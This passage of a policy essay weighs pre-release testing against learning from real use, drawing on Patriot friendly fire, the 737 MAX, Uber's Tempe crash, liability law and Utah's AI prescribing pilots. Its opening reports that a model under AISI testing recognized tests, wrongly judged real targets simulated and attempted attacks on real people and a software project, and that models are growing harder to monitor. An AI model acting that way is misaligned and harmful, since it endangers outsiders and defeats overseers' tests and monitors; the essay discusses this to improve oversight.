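Such models are still worth testing, rather than only watching in use, because recognition doesn't affect all test results equally. Good behavior in a test the model has recognized is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, but a developer who sees bad behavior has learned something important before any customer has the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend taking bad behavior seriously even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. They were investigating a test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people. In later reconstructions it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so a tester who excused bad behavior in supposed simulations would have excused that attack.

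Monitoring has this problem too. In a common method, one AI model reads another's actions and written reasoning so that it can stop that model before it does damage. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A model that can recognize a test may also recognize a monitor, and if it can do more of a task without writing out its reasoning, the monitor has less to read. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

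The weakness of tests is a good reason to add monitoring but a poor reason to drop tests, since both can fail for the same reason. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight of advanced AI into three activities: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. Each can catch things the others miss. An audit can find a fault before anyone is exposed to it, monitoring can find one that appears only with real users, and an investigation can find one that both missed, as Anthropic's did in August.

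Field data can also improve the tests. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, which should reveal which tests predict how a model will behave. Developers can also build tests from tasks that customers gave earlier models, with private details removed. These tests should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary work than invented scenarios are. The method doesn't work for abilities that no earlier model had, because there are no records yet of customers using them.

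## Who bears the harm when testing is cut

The inequality T × C + L > H adds up gains and harms without regard to who receives them. A product that made a million customers slightly better off and killed 20 people who never bought it could satisfy the inequality. We can distinguish between the people affected by asking whether they chose the product, whether they gain from it, and whether they can end their exposure without more hardship than they can bear.

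| Person at risk | Did they choose it? | Do they gain from it? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on a new pill | Yes, on a doctor's advice | Yes, if it works | Usually, by stopping the pill |
| Soldier with a new rifle | No, the army chose it | Yes, if it works | No |
| Airline passenger | They chose the flight, but seldom the type of aircraft | A little, through cheaper or more frequent flights | Only before takeoff |
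| Pedestrian near a self-driving test car | No | Perhaps years later, if the cars make roads safer | Only by staying off the street |
| Civilian in a war zone | No | Only if the weapon protects them | Often not |
| Clerk whose employer installs new software | No | Sometimes | Only by changing jobs |

The first two questions identify affected third parties. The third question adds people such as soldiers, who may gain a great deal from a weapon but can't refuse to carry it.

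Even a patient's choice depends on testing. People who took Vioxx chose it, but they didn't know it could cause heart attacks. If a government cuts the tests, patients can still say yes or no, but they know less about what they are agreeing to.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot air defense system missed some key requirements in its 2002 operational test, but the Army took it to war in Iraq the next year. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

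DOT&E credits the 2002 test with predicting Patriot's good performance against simple missiles. It does not claim that testers foresaw the friendly fire, or specify which requirements the system missed. The public record doesn't show that the Army ignored a warning of these deaths from the test.

Testers could hardly have found the danger by counting mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake to rule out a rate that high.

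The warning came from training exercises instead. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio signal to show that the aircraft is friendly. The encrypted version had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board could not understand why nobody had the will to fix it.

The Tornado's IFF was not responding on the night of the accident. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes this to a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not display. As the Tornado descended toward its base in Kuwait, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications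 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

American investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army had designed those procedures for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Even a test too small to measure the rate of mistakes might have exposed that mismatch if it had included a realistic mix of many friendly aircraft and very few missiles.

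At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported concerns that the system was too complex and too poorly tested to deploy. But leaving Patriot at home would have exposed the troops on the ground to nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board proposed repairing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and letting operators control more of the system. These remedies would have been much less dangerous for those troops than going without Patriot.

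Troops on the ground got most of the protection, while aircrews bore the risk of friendly fire. The Tornado's crew had no say in how the US Army ran its batteries and no way to avoid the danger. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could have followed it only if they had known about the failure.

Civilians have even less influence over the weapons around them. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, and those that don't explode can kill whoever finds them later. The Israeli M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism, and its defenders cited tests in which about 1 percent or fewer failed to explode. After Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites for a report published by Norwegian People's Aid and put the failure rate at about 10 percent. Learning from use works badly here because farmers and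 children find the unexploded bomblets, usually after the army has left.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but has long deputized manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking. They are meant to handle routine items while the FAA's own engineers concentrate on new or dangerous ones. In 2012 Congress told the agency to consider using these deputies more widely. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, told Claims Journal (2019) that the point was "speed", because Boeing did not want the delays of thorough certification.

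Manufacturers kept complaining after the MAX was certified. In *Improving America's Competitiveness*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued for a 2018 bill by citing "unnecessary delays." It also cited a company that put the cost of one late certification at about $10 million a month, which is a real cost of waiting but falls on the manufacturer.

After two MAX crashes killed 346 people, the same committee investigated, by then under Democratic control. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32 percent) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87 percent) by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing had about 1,500 deputies. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of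 the deputies said they had experienced "undue pressure". Deputies also had to go through Boeing's managers to raise most concerns with the FAA.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the aircraft, unions representing the agency's staff warned it about its plans to check less in advance and audit more afterwards. They said that relying on correcting unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service was "fundamentally flawed", because passengers would be on board when the faults appeared.

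The critical fault was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wrong reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly and in time, but in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this.

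The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two less political investigations support the report's main criticism. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) came from an international panel that the FAA itself had set up. According to the House report, the panel found that the FAA could not independently assess Boeing's work on MCAS. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's deputies were not independent enough.

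The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so nobody had skipped a required test. Delegation by itself doesn't explain the crashes, because it seems to work well for familiar designs. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Delegation failed when Boeing, under commercial pressure, changed a critical system and nobody outside the company understood the change.

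#### Flying while waiting for the fix

The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX was in Indonesia in October 2018. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. It expected the fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years, or one every two years, was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. By March 2019 there were only 387, or 8 percent of that fleet, so the same risk per aircraft implies about one crash every 25 years, and a 2 or 3 percent chance of one before July. FAA officials may have considered that tolerable for a few months. But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly. If ten in 100 did, the chance was more than 20 percent. The second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on March 10.

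Passengers couldn't weigh any of this, because they didn't know about the estimate. Boeing and the airlines gained from keeping the aircraft in service, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the crashes.

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a Congressional Research Service report (Elias, 2021), explains that in December 2020 Congress repealed two 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to certify aircraft faster. The new law also made it illegal to put undue pressure on manufacturers' deputies.

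### A test car in Tempe

An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of March 18, 2018, as she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona after a dispute with California, which insisted on a permit. Arizona's governor had welcomed the company and criticized California for too much bureaucracy.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her previous path with each change, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added that delay so that false alarms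 wouldn't cause sudden stops.

A human operator was supposed to prevent such accidents, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. The company also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17, and slowed to less than ten miles an hour in the other three.

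The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight, and noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossing outside a crosswalk. But pedestrians often cross where they shouldn't, and Uber could have tested how its car handled that on a closed track with a dummy. Instead it found out on a public road, which made Herzberg part of a test she knew nothing about.

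In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack a real software project and its maintainers, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute found no resulting harm, but the incident shows that testing can also put outsiders at risk.

### Who pays afterwards

Companies take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose releasing a product a year early earns a company $10 million and causes $30 million of harm, of which the company pays $5 million in refunds and damages. It comes out $5 million ahead, so it releases early. If it had to pay the full $30 million, it would wait. In practice, several legal rules widen the gap between the harm a company causes and what it pays.

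Software companies limit their liability by contract. Delta Air Lines put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike answered that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. The stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. Some sued the company, but in 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the law deregulating airlines barred their claims.

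A contract can also shift losses from faulty software onto the people who have to use it. British subpostmasters, who run post offices as small businesses, had to use an accounting system called Horizon or give up their livelihoods. The Post Office accepted Horizon in 1999 although trials had turned up accounting discrepancies. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmasters responsible under their contracts, made many of them pay from their savings and prosecuted hundreds. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could produce such shortfalls.

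Governments have stronger protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. In 1984, in a case about a fire on a Boeing 707, it ruled that people cannot sue the government over how it chooses to check aircraft for compliance. A 1988 ruling also protects contractors if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. When the family of the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile sued its manufacturer, Raytheon, the government invoked state secrets, and a judge dismissed the case.

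There are good reasons to protect governments from some lawsuits. If the FAA had to pay for every crash, its officials would have another motive to delay good aircraft. But when a government that can't be sued cuts a test, it saves money on testing without having to pay for any harm that results.

The "any lawful use" terms that Hegseth wants in AI contracts could leave a similar gap. A supplier may have tested its model for writing reports and warned against using it to select targets. The terms would still let the military use it for targeting if the law allows it. The supplier would then argue that the military made the decision, and the military has its immunity. Some suppliers might still be liable, because it is unclear how courts would apply the 1988 ruling to a commercial AI model that the government didn't specify.

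Even where victims can sue, the payments may not match the harm. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to the families of the dead to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The families could also sue Boeing separately, and many did, but the airlines had a contract and records of their losses from the grounding.

All of these remedies require somebody to know that the harm occurred. In 2021 the US road safety regulator introduced the first federal rule requiring companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, which is why outsiders can now check much of Waymo's safety record. No comparable rule covers people whose benefit claims an AI system wrongly refuses, and they may never learn that software was involved. If nobody is responsible for counting a harm, officials are likely to treat it as zero when they estimate H, which will make cutting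 the test look less harmful than it is.

### Society as a laboratory

Mike Martin, a philosopher, and Roland Schinzinger, an engineer, argued in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is a form of social experiment. Engineers always work with incomplete knowledge, and they learn how a product behaves partly by watching people use it. Unlike most clinical trials, these experiments usually have no comparison group, and most of the subjects don't know they are taking part. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers have duties to the public much like those of medical researchers to their patients, including obtaining informed consent.

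A developer can't get consent from every pedestrian in Tempe, and for such cases Martin and Schinzinger accept consent by proxy. The developer must make public what a reasonable person would want to know, and a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure must agree on their behalf. Arizona's elected governor could claim to have been such a proxy, but he and the voters would have needed to know about the one-second pause and the disabled brakes, and Uber hadn't told them.

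Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, thinks consent is too narrow a test for technologies that affect whole populations. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for responsible experiments in society, based on principles of medical ethics. Several concern learning and control, such as monitoring results, expanding gradually and being willing to stop. Others concern fairness, including approval by democratically legitimate bodies, extra protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of risks and benefits. The table applies five of the conditions to a drug trial and to two of the cases above, though the judgments in it are not van de Poel's.

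| Condition | Phase 3 drug trial | Uber in Tempe | 737 MAX between the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Largely met, since laboratory work and smaller trials come first | Not met, since a closed track was available | Not met, since engineers could study MCAS without passengers |
| Subjects know about the experiment | Yes, in writing | No | Pilots received instructions, but passengers did not know the estimated risk |
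| Subjects can withdraw | At any time | Only by avoiding the roads | Only by avoiding the aircraft |
| Developers contain the risk | Doctors monitor the patients | One distracted operator | Dependent on pilots reacting in time |
| Harm is reversible or compensated | Varies, as US law does not require compensation | Death, followed by a settlement with relatives | Deaths, followed by payments to families |

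Van de Poel doesn't require every project to meet all the conditions, so people can disagree about how much weight each deserves. Democratic approval is particularly hard to judge. Congress passed the 2012 aviation law by a large majority, and in that sense Americans approved of more delegation. But foreign airlines operated both flights that crashed, and most of the people killed had no vote on how the FAA certified aircraft. Only eight of the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight were US citizens.

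Critics can object that if every new product is an experiment, the word "experiment" no longer distinguishes a reckless release from a careful one. Van de Poel answers by asking whether the experiment is acceptable instead of whether the release is an experiment. That seems right, but it makes his conditions more useful for comparing two ways of releasing a product than for deciding whether to release it.

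### People harmed by waiting

Delay also harms people who had no say in it, which gives the case for lighter testing its strength. A woman with advanced lung cancer didn't choose the FDA's timetable, gains little from a trial that will end after her death, and can't escape her illness. By the three questions, she is in much the same position as Herzberg, though her death is less visible. So is a pedestrian killed by a drunk driver while regulators hold back a safer self-driving car. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modeled that delay in 2017. In some of their scenarios, waiting until self-driving cars were nearly perfect, rather than introducing them when they were slightly safer than human drivers, led to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades.

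Some philosophers hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which would justify holding a new product to a higher standard than the existing danger. Others count the deaths equally. Even on the second view, patients and pedestrians need different remedies, because a patient can often accept a risk without imposing it on anyone else. Under the FDA's expanded access program, seriously ill people can take an unapproved drug outside a trial while the trial continues. The agency allows nearly all requests, but the manufacturer has to agree to supply the drug and somebody has to pay for it.

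A city can't limit encounters with self-driving cars to pedestrians who accept the risk, but it can look at deaths in each group as well as the total. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year in some region, and self-driving cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but deaths among pedestrians, who didn't choose the cars, would rise by 50 percent. If the cars would kill only 15 pedestrians, pedestrians would be safer too, and it would be much harder to argue for delay on their behalf. To tell these two cases apart before the cars are widespread, somebody has to test how well they detect pedestrians.

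## When early fielding is the better choice

Nobody can look up the harm H in the inequality T × C + L > H, but breaking it into parts makes it easier to estimate for a particular test. The parts also help identify products that are good candidates for early release.

### A rule for one more test

Suppose a developer has a product ready and can either release it now or run one more test first. The test is worth the delay if

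p × q × h × D > b × T,

where

- p is the chance that the product has a serious fault
- q is the chance that the test would find the fault
- h is the harm the fault would do in each month of full use
- D is the number of months until data from use reveal the fault and somebody stops the harm
- b is the benefit of the product in each month of full use, which is the C of the earlier inequality
- T is the number of months by which the test delays the release.

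The left side is the expected harm that the test prevents. If the developer releases the product at once, the expected harm is p × h × D. If it tests first, the test misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so the expected harm is p × (1 − q) × h × D. Testing therefore reduces expected harm by p × q × h × D. The right side is what users lose by waiting. Learning from use, L in the earlier inequality, affects this one only through D, because better data let the developer stop a fault sooner.

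In an invented example, p = 0.1, q = 0.8 and T = 6, and a fault does 20 times as much harm in a month as the product does good, so h = 20b. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 20b × D, or 1.6b × D, and the right side is 6b. If the fault would last six months, the left side is 9.6b, and the developer should test. If data from use would stop the fault within one month, the left side is at most 1.6b, and the developer should release the product. The two sides are equal when D is 3.75 months. Only D differs between the two cases, so the developer can't decide whether to run the test from its quality alone.

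Now suppose the fault would last six months but the company expects to pay for only half of the harm. It compares 4.8b, rather than the full 9.6b, with 6b and releases a product it should have tested. To make the right decision, it would have to expect to pay for more than 62.5 percent of the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a much fuller model, in which unregulated AI companies are unlikely to limit the risks as much as society would want.

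It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and test when release is better. If the fault would last three months, the harm is 4.8b and the benefit is still 6b, so the developer should release. But an official who gets all the blame for the harm and credit for only half the benefit compares 4.8b with 3b and asks for the test. Critics say FDA officials face this kind of imbalance between blame and credit.

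A staged release can beat both choices. The table uses the same product, with a fault that takes six months to stop.

| Choice | Benefit in the first six months | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 6b | 12b | −6b |
| Test for six months, then release to everyone | 0 | 2.4b | −2.4b |
| Release to a tenth of users for six months, then to everyone | 0.6b | 1.2b | −0.6b |

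The staged release does best here because the small first group always finds the fault, while the test misses it one time in five. Assuming the group always finds it is generous, since a small group can miss a rare fault.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts harm only until somebody stops the fault. This makes sense for a website that shows the wrong opening hours, but much less for a death or an unexploded bomblet that stays in a field for 20 years. One can add the lasting damage to h, but waiting still has some value even when the two sides are equal, because a developer that waits can release the product next month, while releasing it now may cause harm that can't be undone.

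People also seldom know p. In the example with the six-month fault, testing is worthwhile if p is above 6.25 percent. With the one-month fault, p has to be above 37.5 percent. A developer who knows only that p is between 3 and 20 percent should release early if the fault is the one-month kind, but can't tell what to do if it's the six-month kind. Developers also tend to underestimate p, judging by the optimistic schedules of weapons programs and drug companies' hopes after phase 2.

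One answer is a policy that does tolerably well however the learning turns out. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for such a policy in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). In their model, scientists and companies know more about a new technology than the regulator does, but have little reason to report it truthfully. The policy with the best worst case is a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. They compare this to a regulatory sandbox.

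Finally, the rule leaves out what a rival gains during the delay. If an enemy gains r for each month of delay, the right side becomes (b + r) × T. In the case with the six-month fault, any r above 0.6b reverses the decision. Hegseth's argument for accepting more risk depends on r being large, and in a war it may be. But fielding a weapon prevents those gains only if the weapon works, and commanders who rely on one that doesn't may be worse off than they would be without it.

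### Four models that disagree

Economists and policy researchers have built more detailed models of the same choice. Their conclusions differ mostly because they assume different things about how people learn of a danger and whether people can then reverse the choice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the case for going slowly. In its model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a powerful new technology such as generative AI. The technology makes each sector more productive but may also turn out to be open to misuse, and society learns about that risk over time. The best path is gradual and typically "convex", meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology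 also does more damage when people misuse it. Quartz reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively propose a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

The result depends on learning that comes with time rather than use. If society learns as much in a year of light use as in a year of heavy use, it loses only the forgone benefits by waiting, and industries don't come to depend on something they may have to give up.

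Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, challenges that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, delaying adoption also delays learning, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use, including misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

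Gans is probably right about harms like these, because no laboratory can reproduce a school system in which every student has a chatbot. But learning from use doesn't require everybody to use the product. If the harm shows up in the first thousand schools, adding the next hundred thousand provides little new information and exposes many more students. His conclusion also holds only if someone acts on the data, which took years with the asthma inhaler of the 1960s.

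Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model learning both before and after a product's release. In the first phase, a company pays for experiments and decides whether to introduce the product or abandon it. In the second, people keep learning about the product while it is in use, possibly at a different speed, and it is withdrawn if enough bad news arrives. They compare three ways for a government to influence this process: approving products in advance, withdrawing them later, and making companies pay for harm.

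They argue that the right approach to liability depends on how much the product benefits people other than its maker. If it benefits them a lot, the law should shield the company from lawsuits, since fear of being sued could stop it from developing the product. Liability is useful when those benefits are small, because it discourages companies from experimenting too much. The fear of lawsuits is realistic, as Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. In another paper, however, Gans finds that in many scenarios, rules that apply after the harm, especially liability, work better than restrictions in advance.

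Henry and his colleagues also conclude that where governments do require approval, the standard should be lenient. That advice depends on regulators being able to withdraw approval effectively. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines what happens when withdrawal is expensive. A regulator learns whether a merger harms the public only after the companies have merged, when separating them is expensive. In some circumstances, the regulator should even promise not to review the merger again. It then has only one chance to get the decision right, so it has much less reason to be lenient.

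The last of the four models, by Kalra and Groves, compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes the 500 scenarios they ran, which vary how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. The 10 percent policy saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions, and in the long term in all of them, according to passages from their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

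This result depends partly on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road. That is plausible because developers get more data, though Waymo collected a great deal of data while opening one city at a time. The more important assumption is that the cars are 10 percent safer on the day regulators allow them. In the terms of the rule, Kalra and Groves set p, the chance of a serious fault, to zero for the fleet as a whole. In practice, somebody has to measure that 10 percent. RAND's earlier study found that detecting a 20 percent reduction in deaths would take about 11 billion miles, and detecting a reduction half that size takes roughly four times as many. Regulators would have to rely on injury data, simulations and closed-track tests instead. The model is a good argument against waiting for perfect cars, but a regulator who accepted it would still need a very good testing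 program.

### Conditions for early release

Early release is a reasonable choice if h and D are both small and the person who decides counts all of the harm.

For h to stay small, each failure should do little damage, and the damage should end when the use ends. A developer can achieve this by choosing a safe first use for the product or limiting the number of early users.

D is the time it takes to notice a fault plus the time it takes to stop the harm, and a product can do well on one and badly on the other. Repairs were the slow part after CrowdStrike's faulty update, whereas with Vioxx the slow part was recognizing how serious the danger was. Early release therefore needs both quick detection and a recall that works on the units people already have.

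The people at risk should also have agreed to the risk, or somebody should compensate them. This is partly for fairness, as with the three questions about choice, gain and exit. Compensation also makes the company take into account harm it would otherwise ignore.

Even a company that pays in full may be too optimistic about p and D, since its own engineers estimate them. Someone independent should therefore be able to see the data and stop the use, and be willing to do so. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but didn't.

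A product can sometimes make up for missing one of these conditions. For example, Ukrainian drone crews don't choose their equipment, but a failed drone costs little and the workshop can change the next batch. Irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk is much harder to make up for, because more data will not help them and any compensation goes to their families.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

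Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been writing initial prescriptions for acne in Utah. Users, who must be adults, pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their faces and some health information, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system then chooses from a fixed list of topical treatments. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed people, so Nolla needed an agreement under Utah's regulatory sandbox, which lets the state relax a rule for one company for a limited time. The pilot lasts a year.

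Oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them afterwards, daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This second stage lasts until the 500th patient, though KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers about 500 more patients. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes two physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly samples of at least 10 percent in the third.

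By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without an error would put the error rate below about 3 percent, and 500 would put it below about 0.6 percent. These limits apply only to mistakes that a physician can recognize from the photographs and the patient's answers. A reviewer who approves a cream can't know that the patient will react badly to it, although the weekly check-ins may reveal the reaction.

A perfect record is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4 percent, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. Many disagreements will be harmless, as when a doctor would have picked a different cream. The state allows for some disagreement. Before a pilot can apply to move to the second stage, physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of its decisions,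 and it must not have missed any "hard stops", which are cases the system has to refuse or pass to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient. But 100 patients are too few to check the 95 percent standard reliably. A system with four disagreements in 100 would pass, though its true rate of disagreement could still be about 9 percent. The state's own description refers to "hundreds of cases", which would be a better basis.

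#### How the pilot meets the conditions

The harm is probably small. Creams such as tretinoin and azelaic acid can irritate the skin, but the irritation usually fades when the patient stops using them. If a fault did twice as much harm each month as the treatment does good (h = 2b), and the other numbers stayed the same as in the first example, the fault would have to go unnoticed for more than three years before a six-month test was worth the delay. The worst realistic mistake is treating something more serious as acne, which might lead a patient who trusts the app to put off seeing a dermatologist.

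Detection is quick in the first two stages and weaker in the third. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 0.6 percent are wrong, patients would get six wrong prescriptions. If physicians check 10 percent of the prescriptions, they would see none of the wrong ones in more than half of such months. The state therefore also relies on other signals, such as complaints, and requires an immediate review of any reported injury or disagreement between a clinician and the system.

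The recall is the strongest part of the arrangement. Nolla must report a severe injury or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and that report immediately stops the system from prescribing on its own. Physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The state may also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A patient who already has a tube of the wrong cream can stop using it.

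Patients choose the service and get its benefits. They keep the right to sue for malpractice, and Nolla must carry insurance or be able to cover claims itself. Few other people face any risk. The main exception is the risk from overprescribing clindamycin, one of the permitted drugs, because overuse of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria that can infect anyone.

The pilot is weakest on independence. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The state describes the two physicians in the first stage as "independent", but that may mean only that they decide separately from each other. The office above them has objectives that include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. Its director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that companies "just submit" figures such as the number of patients and any outcomes they have observed. The office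 says it also verifies the key figures and that outside auditors examine the system's decisions.

The state's physicians have already tried to stop Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, which is run by a company called Doctronic and renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In a letter of April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and it called for a halt. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he was afraid that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused, and in its reply the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed to the agreement's safeguards and promised to involve the board more in future. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and the state says members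 took part in developing Nolla's pilot, but the board can't stop a pilot.

The FDA might be able to require a review of Nolla's system. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. The state says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which doesn't answer her question.

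On balance, Nolla's pilot is a good candidate for early release. The company says it had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, so the pilot adds to earlier testing instead of replacing it. An auditor who has no stake in the product and can send it back to full review would provide most of what the pilot lacks.

Doctronic's pilot is a harder case because its list covered 192 drugs, some much more dangerous than acne cream. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no errors in 250 patients would put the average error rate below about 1.2 percent, but 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug. The state later changed the agreement to require 250 prescriptions in each group of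 medications before that group can move to the next stage. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, still objects that in pilots like these, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Fadul would eventually like Nolla's system to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in using AI for urinary tract infections and influenza. Doctors usually treat those infections with pills, and a missed kidney infection can put someone in hospital within days. However well the system treats acne in adults, those results would include no cases relevant to these uses.
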